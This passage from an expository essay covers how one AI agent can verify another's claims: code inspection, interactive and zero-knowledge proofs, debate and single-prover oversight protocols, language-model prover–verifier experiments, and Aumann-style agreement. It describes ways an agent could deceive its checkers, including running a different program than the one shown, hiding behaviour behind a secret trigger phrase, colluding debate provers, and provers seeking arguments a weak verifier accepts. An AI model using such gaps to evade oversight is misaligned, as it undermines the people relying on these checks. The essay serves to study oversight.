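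An agent could also send one program and run another. Optimists reply that which program runs is a fact about a physical machine, so an inspector could establish it, for example by examining the machine's memory or checking its logs against its behaviour. Sceptics answer that an inspector can use logs to confirm that a program ran, but not that nothing else ran beside it. An inspector who knew how much computing power the machine had could fill its spare capacity with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. But an agent with a faster way of solving them than the inspector expected would still have capacity to run something else.

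Showing the code may also reveal the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules, so that an agent can show only the strategy. They also suggest a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. No mediator has to make any decisions, but both sides have to trust whoever built the box.

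Some people would avoid inspection by having the two agents jointly build a third, on neutral ground, to act for both. The two would still have to agree on the third agent's goals, and each would need to know that the other hadn't kept the means to act on its own.

For agents based on neural networks, reading the code may be the hardest part. The program that runs a language model is short, and the model's answers depend almost entirely on billions of weights that researchers can interpret only to a small extent. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are yet as transparent as their model requires. A planning agent that can't read a network could still run a copy of it inside a secure box. It could then send as many probes as its computing budget allows, with a true reset before each one and without the haulage firm seeing the questions. Even so, it would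 be unlikely to find a behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

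## Letting the tested agent prove its claim

In the cases so far, the tested agent has answered questions, kept quiet or tried to hide something. An agent that wants others to believe it can also help with the test. The routing agent knows its own roads and records, so it can pick out evidence that makes the planning agent's checking easier. But because the routing agent is the one under test, the method has to work even if it lies.

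An interactive proof does this. A powerful agent, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier, that a statement is true. They exchange messages in rounds, the verifier makes some of its choices at random, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The standard definition, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give in *How to Avoid Debate*, has two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules always convinces the verifier.
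- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small stated probability, whatever it does and however much it can compute.

A failure of soundness corresponds to a miss, and a failure of completeness to a false alarm.

### Two maps and a secret choice

Suppose the routing agent has two road maps. Each has six depots and six roads, and every depot lies on exactly two roads. On the first map the roads form one ring, and on the second they form two separate triangles. The routing agent claims that no renaming of the depots would turn one map into the other. (In mathematical terms, the maps are graphs and the claim is that they are not isomorphic.) With six depots, anyone can see that this is true. With many thousands, a planning agent with little computing power may be unable to check it, but it can still test the claim:

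1. The planning agent tosses a coin to choose one of the maps and keeps the choice secret.
2. It gives the depots on that map new names at random and sends the result.
3. The routing agent says which map it came from.

If the maps really differ, a prover that can recognise them answers correctly every time. If they are the same apart from the names, a renamed map is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1/2^20, less than one in a million, whatever the size of the maps.

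The same test works for other things that the tester can't tell apart. Suppose the routing agent claims it can distinguish the temperature logs of refrigerated vans from those of insulated ones, while the planning agent sees no difference. Twenty correct answers in a row would be strong evidence that the routing agent can tell them apart, but wouldn't show how it does so. Random renaming removes everything from a map except its shape, but no equally thorough method exists for logs, so the agent might be reading a serial number. Passing the test also doesn't show what the agent believes about the vans, or whether it uses the distinction when it decides which vans will carry vaccine.

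Failing the test shows even less, because an agent can pretend that it can't tell two things apart. So the planning agent can't use this test to confirm that the routing agent treats two depots as interchangeable.

An honest agent may also make mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of getting all 20 answers right. Lowering the pass mark to 15 raises its chance of passing to 99%, but a guesser then passes 2% of the time.

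### What zero knowledge adds

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one in which the interaction reveals nothing beyond the validity of the claim. The map test has this property only if the planning agent follows the rules, because it then already knows the answer to each question and learns only that the claim is true. A dishonest planning agent could send a competitor's map and find out which of the test's two maps it matches. To prevent this, the tested agent can refuse to answer until the planning agent proves that it made the renamed map itself.

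The opposite claim, that two maps are the same apart from the names, can be proved in a way that protects the prover even from a dishonest verifier. Suppose the routing agent knows the renaming that turns one map into the other but wants to keep it secret, because it would show which coded depots in its files belong to which customers. In each round, the routing agent gives the depots on the first map new random names and sends the resulting map to the planning agent. The planning agent then picks one of the two original maps at random and asks how its names correspond to those on the new map.

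An honest prover can answer both questions. If the two original maps differ, the new map can match only one of them, so a liar fails at least half the time. The planning agent never sees both answers for the same new map, which together would reveal the secret. It could have produced a record of the round alone, by choosing the question first and then renaming the corresponding map. The agent can't learn anything about the secret from a record it could have produced itself, and cryptographers define zero knowledge in these terms.

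Like a private equality test, a zero-knowledge proof about what a sealed file contains doesn't show that the agent acts on the file. To show that, the routing agent would have to prove that a particular program produced its route by reading that file.

Researchers have built proofs of this kind for machine-learning models. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) point out in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that most of them prove that a computation was carried out correctly, which leaves other ways to mislead. For example, a firm could choose easy questions and then prove that its model scored 95% on them.

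### How a prover cuts the tester's work

Couteau and colleagues study claims about how a model performs on average. Suppose the haulage firm says that 90% of its agent's replies to customers are correct, and a person has to read each reply to judge it. The supplier wants to accept the claim if it is true and reject it if the real figure is 85% or less. Working alone, the supplier has to judge about 935 random replies for a 99% chance of the right verdict in either case. It can do less if the firm helps:

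1. The supplier draws 10,000 replies at random and tells the firm which ones they are.
2. The firm judges them all and marks each one right or wrong. The supplier rejects the claim if the firm marks fewer than 89% as right.
3. The supplier then judges 152 of the 10,000 itself, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if it disagrees with any of the firm's marks.

If only 85% of all replies are correct, the share in the sample will almost certainly be below 86%. To reach 89%, the firm has to falsely mark at least 3% of the sample as correct, and the chance that 152 random checks all miss these false marks is about 1% (0.97^152). The table shows what happens when the supplier wants to detect a smaller exaggeration.

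| Real figure that the supplier wants to detect | Replies the supplier judges alone | Replies the supplier judges with help | Replies the firm judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% instead of 90% | about 935 | 152 | 10,000 |
| 89% instead of 90% | about 20,300 | 766 | 250,000 |

When the gap *g* between the two figures becomes five times smaller, the supplier has to do about 22 times as much work alone, but only five times as much if the firm helps. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, a verifier helped by a prover needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/*g*, compared with 1/*g*² without one, and that no protocol can do better. The prover does the remaining work, which is also proportional to 1/*g*².

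Their main protocol uses less bandwidth than this one. In it, the firm first reports only the total number of correct replies, then splits it into subtotals for two halves of the sample, then for quarters, and so on. The supplier follows one secret random path through these splits to a single reply and judges that reply. If the total is inflated, at least one subtotal at each split must be too, so some paths end at a reply wrongly marked correct. The supplier repeats this along other paths until it has enough evidence.

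The supplier still has to draw the whole sample itself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that interacting with the prover cannot reduce the sample below the order of 1/*g*² unless the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. If a public program generates the test questions, the supplier needs only about 1/*g* questions. The two sides could let a future lottery draw determine the questions. The firm would then judge its agent's replies once, and any number of customers could check the result. But the certificate would apply only to generated questions, which may not resemble real ones.

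If the two sides judge replies differently, the method works only if *g* is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree on 2% of replies, a gap of five percentage points shrinks to an effective gap of one, and the number of checks given by the supplier's formula rises 25-fold. If they disagree on 2.5%, the effective gap is zero. The firm also mustn't change its agent after learning the questions.

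### Verifying what another agent has learned

A buyer with enough data can measure a model's accuracy without help, but finding out whether a better model was available is harder. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a buyer trying out a model from a seller who has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model. If the model is right 80% of the time, that may be as good as anyone could achieve, or the seller may have done a poor job.

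In 2021, Shafer, Goldwasser, Rothblum and Yehudayoff had introduced a way to settle such questions, called PAC verification after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. A verifier with some labelled examples gets help from an untrusted prover that has more data or better access. In the basic version, the verifier should accept a rule only if its error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in an agreed class.

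In one setting, the prover can ask for the correct answer to any question it likes, while the verifier gets only random examples. The verifier sends the prover the questions it wants answered, mixed with some whose answers it already has. Suppose it sends 100 questions and can check ten of them. A prover that lies about 20 of the 100 has only about a 10% chance of going undetected, because it can't tell which ten the verifier can check.

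How much a prover can reduce the data needed depends on the VC dimension, *d*, of the class of rules, which is the largest number of questions that the rules can answer in every possible pattern of yes and no. Learning a rule without a prover takes on the order of *d*/ε² examples in the worst case. Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² independent examples even with a prover, so the prover can reduce the data by a factor of at most about √*d*.

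For example, suppose a mountain road is open during up to 50 separate periods in a year, and the routing agent claims to have learned which. Rules of this form have a VC dimension of 100. With ε = 0.05 and ignoring constant factors, learning takes 40,000 observations and verification takes at least 4,000. Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol for these rules that improves on the 2021 protocol. For some other classes, verifying takes almost as much data as learning, so a prover hardly helps.

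A prover can reduce the number of queries more when the verifier has better access to the agent's answers. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (2025) covers verifiers that can draw random answers from any subset they choose. With a prover, such a verifier can test every property that doesn't depend on how the answers are labelled, such as how many different answers an agent gives. The number of queries grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

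### Questions that only a judge can answer

Some claims depend on judgements that no formula can reproduce. Suppose the routing agent has planned 1,000 deliveries, and only an experienced dispatcher can judge whether the driver has enough time for each one. The dispatcher is a black box too, because the agents can ask for verdicts but can't compute them from a rule.

Two classical theorems show that a verifier can check a prover's claim with very little work. In the first, a fast verifier questions a powerful prover and can check any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous number of steps. In the second, the prover writes out a solution so that the verifier only has to read three randomly chosen bits. The proofs turn the computation into polynomials, much as the fingerprint in the previous section did with a list of drive times, so a single wrong step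 shows up almost everywhere. This requires a formula for every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that both theorems are false when the computation can consult a black box.

For example, suppose the routing agent claims that the dispatcher would approve an even number of the 1,000 deliveries. One false verdict can make an odd number look even, and checking the other 999 verdicts wouldn't reveal it. The verifier therefore has to ask the dispatcher about every delivery, which is as much work as having no prover.

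A second prover that wants to expose the first can remove this burden. In the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover A defends the claim and prover B disputes it:

1. A writes out the whole computation, including the 1,000 verdicts it expects from the dispatcher.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, and asks the dispatcher if the step is a verdict.

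If A's record is correct, B can't name a wrong step. If A's claim is false, the record must contain at least one wrong step, which an honest B finds by repeating the computation. The dispatcher gives one verdict whether the plan has a thousand deliveries or a million. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest prover's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than the computation itself. The verifier's time grows with log *T* and the length of a question to the judge, and the number of questions stays constant.

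This version allows the verifier to question separate copies of each prover that can't communicate. With language models, it can get the same effect by removing the earlier messages, a form of reset. Without separate copies or resets, A states what the situation should be halfway through the computation and B chooses the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The verifier has to read a description of the whole situation in every round.

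Real judges don't always give the same verdict, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a verdict as a probability, such as a 75% chance that a random expert finds a flaw in a medical study. A states the probability at each step. If B objects, the verifier asks a sample of experts and checks whether close to 75% of them find a flaw. The number of verdicts needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final result reacts to small errors in the probabilities. *K* is low if the result is an average over many verdicts, and very high if it depends on whether the number of approvals is even.

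The number of verdicts in this version doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large. With the constants printed in the paper, *K* = 1 gives about 20 million samples for the disputed step. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so the verifier has to repeat the debate about 130 times and take the majority result to reach 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to show that the number of verdicts can be constant, and a practical version would need a much smaller number.

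The guarantee holds against a liar with unlimited computing power, as long as the honest prover can write out reasoning that people could check step by step. If no such reasoning exists, a dishonest prover may produce an argument whose flaw is too hard for an honest opponent to find. The method also assumes people judge single steps reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

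### Doing without the second prover

Debate needs two provers with similar abilities and a reason to oppose each other, and at least one must be truthful. The planning agent may have no such opponent to call on. If the haulage firm supplied both provers, they could agree to point only at harmless steps.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. Suppose the routing agent claims that the dispatcher would approve most of its 1,000 deliveries, and it would actually approve 700. At least 200 answers (20%) would have to change to reverse this result, so it easily survives a change to 5% of them.

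In their simplest protocol, the prover first commits to a list of all the questions and verdicts by sending a short hash, which it can't later match to a different list. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list matching the hash and that the computation produces the claimed result from that list. Finally, the verifier picks random entries in the list, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the judge.

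The result is right as long as no more than 5% of the verdicts are false. If more are false, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. For a threshold of ε instead of 5%, the verifier needs to check a number of verdicts proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. Without the commitment, the prover could wait to see which verdicts the verifier wanted to check, answer those truthfully and lie about the rest.

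This protocol is secure only against provers with realistic computing power, because an unlimited one could break the hash. Chen and colleagues give another protocol that is secure against any prover, but if some questions to the judge depend on earlier verdicts, the number of checks also grows with the number of layers of dependence. They also show that a single query is enough if the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, even without any robustness. This could apply to a suitably encoded database, but is unlikely to apply to a dispatcher.

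Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every verdict being right doesn't mean much. They suggest making other tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false verdicts on one question. Suppose the claim is that all of the 1,000 deliveries are feasible, and 11 dispatchers judge each one. To hide one impossible delivery, the prover has to falsify only six of the 11,000 verdicts. Finding one of those six with 99% probability takes about 5,900 random checks, far more than the 1,000 questions needed to ask one dispatcher about each delivery. The claims that matter most to a vaccine supplier may be of this kind.

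*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes another way to work with one prover, in which the verifier restores the prover to a saved state before every query so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier queries. In the experiments, the verifier did less work than direct computation would have taken only for the largest computations, and there the prover did about 60 times as much work as direct computation. Those figures leave out the work of restoring the prover, although a real model would have to copy its state each time. For the majority votes in some experiments, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover, using about as many samples.

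### Do an agent's probabilities fit together?

A prover can also help to show that an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other. Suppose the routing agent gives these four probabilities:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a late delivery if it rains? | 60% |
| How likely is a late delivery if it stays dry? | 20% |
| How likely is it that it rained if the delivery was late? | 75% |
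| How likely is it that it rained if the delivery was on time? | 50% |

The answers can't all be right, although each looks reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the first three imply that the chance of rain is 1/2, while the first two and the last imply that it is 2/3. If the last answer were 1/3, both calculations would give 1/2.

*On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a general test for two quantities when none of the probabilities is zero. The test compares two products for any two values of each quantity, here rain and dry, and late and on time. The first product multiplies the chances of rain given late, late given dry, dry given on time, and on time given rain, which gives 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03. Swapping the two events in each conditional probability gives the second product, 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.06. If the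 two products differ, as they do here, no single set of probabilities for weather and deliveries fits the answers. If they are equal for every choice of values, such a set exists.

Inconsistency therefore has a very short proof, since anyone can check the two products. Proving consistency this way takes far longer. If each quantity has a million possible values, the tester has to make about a trillion comparisons, even with one pair of values as a fixed reference point.

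In August 2026, Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser published a method that uses a prover, in *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models*. According to Couteau and colleagues, it lets a verifier that runs in polynomial time check that a model's conditional probabilities are approximately consistent with some joint distribution, a single assignment of probabilities to all combinations of events. The method is an interactive PCP, in which the verifier questions the prover and reads only a few places in a long written proof. The verifier needs the model as a circuit, so a tester with only black-box access can't use the method.

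Checking an agent's consistency shows whether it has a single belief to compare. The routing agent in the table lacks one, so a planning agent that thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 agrees with it according to one calculation and disagrees according to the other. Consistent agents can still be wrong, and they can still disagree, as when one always puts the chance of rain at 10% and another always puts it at 90%.

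### Language models as provers and verifiers

Researchers have tried to apply these ideas to neural networks, where neither the verifier nor the prover follows a proven strategy. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the two together, treating their exchange as a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can. They prove that ideal versions of their main protocol can handle the same problems as classical interactive proofs. They tested several protocols on a small version of the map problem and, with language models as the agents, on deciding whether computer programs were correct. The training needs tasks with answers that the researchers can check, as they could for both of these.

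In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used language models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover can defend or change its answer. An answer with no verdict after 12 turns counts as rejected. The researchers wanted to know whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed were right more often than the others.

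They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted unchanged | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
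| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right, but it was of little use for Gemini's answers because most of those Flash-Lite didn't accept were right too. In the last row, the accepted answers were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. A tester with no other way to check the answers wouldn't know its verifier was doing this.

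A simpler alternative to the questioning is to repeat a question and accept the answer only if it stays the same. When the researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times, it gave the same answer every time on 72% of them, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This is more accurate than the accepted answers in either of Sonnet's first two rows, but it took eight model calls per question, compared with about three and six for those rows. The two methods catch different mistakes, and 96.3% of answers were right on the 54% of questions where Sonnet always gave the same answer and Haiku also accepted it.

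None of these percentages is a soundness guarantee, which would have to limit the success of every possible prover. These provers were defending what they took to be the right answer, whereas a prover trying to deceive Haiku could look for arguments that Haiku tends to accept. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which the prover was told to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of the attempts, but the tests cover only the deceptions those provers came up with. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which judges were less accurate when they questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, than when they watched two advisers debate.

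A verifier can still have a guarantee if its checks have a known chance of exposing a lie. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem, regardless of the model's arguments. The organiser needs 90 checks to be 99% sure of finding it.

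But people make mistakes when they check. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict once in 1,000 checks, a correct schedule passes all 90 about 91% of the time. At one error in 100, it passes only 40% of the time. More checks reduce misses but add false alarms, so a tired or inexperienced verifier may be unable to keep both acceptably low. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting a task into small checks can help such a verifier, but only if each check becomes easier by enough to offset the larger number of checks.

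## Reaching agreement by conversation

When a probe reveals a conflict, two agents can talk until they agree, as in the earlier proposal to switch from low to high bandwidth. Both agents are honest in this setting, unlike a prover that may lie, and either may change its mind. The length of the conversation depends on what they have in common at the start, and they can agree without sharing what they know.

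### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that agents of a certain kind cannot "agree to disagree". Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, sets out the conditions:

- The agents have a common prior, which means that they gave every possible state of the world the same probability before either learned anything.
- Each agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it learns more.
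- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

The two estimates must then be equal, even if neither agent has any idea what evidence the other has seen.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that the planning agent's estimate is *p* and the routing agent's is *q*. Take the set of all situations consistent with this common knowledge. Whatever information the planning agent has in these situations, its estimate must be *p*, or *p* would not be common knowledge. The probability given the whole set is an average of these estimates, so it is also *p*. The same argument for the routing agent shows that it is *q*. Since the agents have the same prior, these are the same probability, so *p* equals *q*.

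Estimates usually become common knowledge only after several messages. Suppose a van has stopped on a nine-kilometre road and is equally likely to be in any kilometre. The agents want to know whether it is in the tunnel, which covers kilometres 3 and 4. The planning agent's tracker shows only whether the van is in kilometres 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and the routing agent's shows only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both agents know how both trackers work. The van is in kilometre 1, and the agents take turns announcing their probability that it is in the tunnel.

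| Speaker | Estimate | What the estimate reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 1/3 | The van is not in 7–9, or the estimate would be 0 |
| Routing agent | 1/2 | The van is in 1–4, or the estimate would be 0 |
| Planning agent | 1/3 | The van is in 1–3, because a reading of 4–6 would now mean kilometre 4 and an estimate of 1 |
| Routing agent | 1/3 | Nothing new |

The planning agent gives the same estimate twice, and the repetition changes the routing agent's mind. Aaronson credits Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing that if the number of possible states is finite, such an exchange always ends in agreement after a finite number of messages.

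Agents who meet Aumann's conditions don't argue the way people do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both meet the conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else Bob knows, but she has no reason to expect him to move only part of the way.

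### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson wanted to know whether honest agents might disagree simply because reaching agreement takes too long. He counted two agents as agreeing if, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they agree in this sense after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

The proof tracks the square of each estimate, averaged over all the states the world might be in. The listener's new estimate takes account of everything the speaker's estimate reveals, so its average square exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates. Each time the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than *δε*². Since no estimate is above 1, neither is the average square, so this can happen at most 1/(*δε*²) times. In the tunnel example, the average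 square for the four announcements is 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27, and the agents agree once it stops rising.

For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, and for ε = 0.01 it is 10,000. The table adds the effect of δ.

| Largest gap allowed (ε) | Chance of a larger gap (δ) | Most messages needed | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 | about 83 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 | about 14 hours |
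| 0.01 | 10% | 100,000 | about 6 days |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1,000,000 | about 58 days |

The limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know, so it is the same whether each has ten facts or a billion. Computing an arbitrary function of all their facts, even roughly, would instead take a number of bits proportional to the number of facts.

The agents can avoid sending exact probabilities, which can take many bits to write down, by imagining a third party that hears every message and has no private information. Each agent works out what this listener would estimate, then says only whether its own estimate is higher, lower or about the same, which takes two bits. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(*δε*²). The proof gives an upper limit of 3,072/(*δε*²), or about three million messages for the first row of the table, but Aaronson did not try to make the constant small.

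These are upper limits, and the tunnel example took only four messages. Aaronson also constructed cases in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages. Each agent has a long list of plus and minus signs, and the quantity they are estimating depends on products of signs from both lists. The first message reveals one sign, which settles one disagreement. But from it the listener also learns how to count one of its own signs, which creates a new disagreement of the same size. In these cases the agents could finish in two messages by sending several signs at once, with more random errors further down the list. Aaronson could not rule out that some method does this well in every case. His best lower limit that applies to every method is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

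The guarantee also depends on the prior, because δ is a probability that the agents calculate from it. If the prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one in which they fail to agree. Both agents start the conversation expecting to agree, and the theorem proves only that their shared prior justifies this expectation.

### Agreeing without sharing information

Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and want to know whether the two results match. Each agent says that the probability is 1/2. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because the other would have said 1/2 whichever side its coin showed. Repeating the exchange doesn't help. The agents agree and all of Aumann's conditions hold, even though they could find the answer by telling each other what they saw.

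The average squared estimate used in the proof starts at 1/4 here and never rises, whereas it would be 1/2 if both agents could see both coins. The proof shows that this average can't rise forever, but not that it rises as far as the agents' combined information would allow.

The same thing can happen at a depot. Suppose the loading bay has one of two kinds of lock and the driver has one of two kinds of key. The planning agent knows which lock it is, the routing agent knows which key it is, and both give the delivery a 50% chance of succeeding. If the supplier tests for agreement by comparing these figures, the agents will pass, but the driver will be unable to open the door half the time.

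One message about part of the problem would settle whether the key fits. If the planning agent says which lock the bay has, the routing agent will know the answer, and its next estimate will be 0 or 1. In the earlier tests, asking about intermediate steps found conflicts with less probing. Here it is the only way to discover that the agents have something to discuss, because their final estimates never differ.

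Agents can also agree because they ignored their evidence. Aaronson points out that if two agents both answer 1/3 to everything, they agree before they exchange a message. He therefore counts agreement between agents with limited computing power only if they made a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians would.

### When the agents start from different priors

Without a common prior, agents can know all of each other's evidence and still disagree. Suppose the planning agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the coast road will flood, and the routing agent starts with 1/5. Both then see a forecast that is twice as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't. The planning agent's estimate rises to 2/3 and the routing agent's to 1/3, and neither has any more evidence to share.

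Cowen and Hanson, whose argument Aaronson recounts, question whether such a difference in priors can be reasonable. If something like a school or a career caused it, the two people had the same prior before then, and the difference comes from experience they could discuss like any other evidence. If the cause goes back to their genes, each has to explain why their own belief, which depends on an accident of birth, deserves more trust than the other's. This argument is about what agents ought to do, but an agent built on a trained network may have no record of what shaped its prior, and so may be unable to treat those influences as evidence.

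In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) analyses agents without a common prior. *N* agents must agree on *M* questions, each about a set of *D* possible states. On every question, every pair of agents must end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The difference between two priors, ν, is the sum of the gaps between the probabilities they assign to each state. For the flood, ν is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

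Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange. Each holds up to a constant factor and in the worst case, meaning that some questions and priors require that many bits.

| Which conversations the bound covers | Bits needed, at least on the order of |
|---|---|
| All | *MN*² log(1/ε) |
| Smooth ones | *MN*² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those with gradual updates that first establish a common prior | *MN*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) |

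The second and third bounds are for at least two questions, more than two states per question, and priors that differ by at least ν, which is above 0 and at most 1. They also have conditions of their own:

- In the second, the agents' beliefs must be closer together at the end than at the start. More exactly, their total variation distance must be at most *c*ν, where *c* is less than 1/2 − δ/ν, and δ must be less than ν/2.
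- In the third, a message of *b* bits may change the relative likelihood of two states by a factor of at most *β*^*b*, for some fixed *β* above 1. The agents must also reach a common prior by satisfying a set of equations from Hellman and Samet. Finally, what the agents know at the start must link all the states in chains, with exactly one chain between any two states. *D* here is the number of states for the question that has the fewest.

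The second bound is at most twice the first when ε is 1/2 or less and the logarithm is to base 2, because ν is at most 1. The third bound can be far higher because the number of states grows so fast. Ten roads that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible states, and twenty have over a million. The next table gives the bounds for 1,000 questions, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

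| Bound | Two agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27,000 bits | 17 million bits |
| Third, with ten roads | 436,000 bits | 273 million bits |
| Third, with twenty roads | 419 million bits | 262 billion bits |

The third bound is consistent with Aaronson's limit, which doesn't depend on the number of states. In the third bound, *D* appears only multiplied by ν, so that term goes to zero as the priors converge. The large number of bits is needed to reconcile the priors.

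Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds. For each question, the agents exchange estimates and rule out states until their remaining beliefs could all have come from a single prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's method. This takes at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term has the same form as the third lower bound, but the second term grows much faster with the number of agents than any of the lower bounds.

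Nayebi mainly considers people and AI systems that have to agree on what the systems should aim for, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, so people should choose a small set of objectives. The bounds support this only if the number of questions or states is enormous, since the amount of communication grows only in proportion to *M*. Two programs could exchange the 419 million bits in the table as a 52-megabyte file, but an exchange with a person, at two bits per message and five seconds for each message, would take 33 years.

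### The work of computing each message

A short conversation can require an enormous amount of computation. To interpret an announcement, an agent has to consider everything the other might know and what it would have said in each case. With 10,000 yes-or-no facts there are 2^10,000 possible states, so no agent can check them all.

In Aaronson's solution, the agents estimate their probabilities from random samples. These estimates are slightly wrong, and when an agent's true estimate is close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny error can make it send the wrong one. The agents therefore add a little random noise to every message, even if they can compute exactly. The noise hides the small errors, and the agents still agree after at most 2/(*δε*²) messages. An observer who knew everything the agents knew and read the whole conversation could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians.

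The number of samples doesn't depend on how many facts the agents have, but it grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, that exponent is on the order of a billion. Aaronson said the procedure was not practical, though he expected that others could improve it considerably.

Nayebi considers two agents with a common prior that only need to come within 1/2 of each other half the time. The formula gives about 10^(10^13) steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But two agents that ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would meet this standard at once. The formula gives an upper limit on the steps needed to imitate perfect Bayesians by this method, and agents that only want to agree may need far fewer.

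Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods that rely on sampling. If two priors differ by ν only because of one rare event, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples before they start talking. For a difference of one in a million, that is about a million samples, which is similar to the number of random probes needed.

With more than two agents, the difficulty is working out who has heard what from whom. Suppose one driver's report multiplies the odds that a bridge is closed by four. An agent that starts at 50% goes to 80% after hearing one such report. If it instead hears from two colleagues, it should go to 94% if they spoke to different drivers, but only to 80% if they spoke to the same one. In a large network, the agent would have to trace every opinion back through everyone who might have influenced it.

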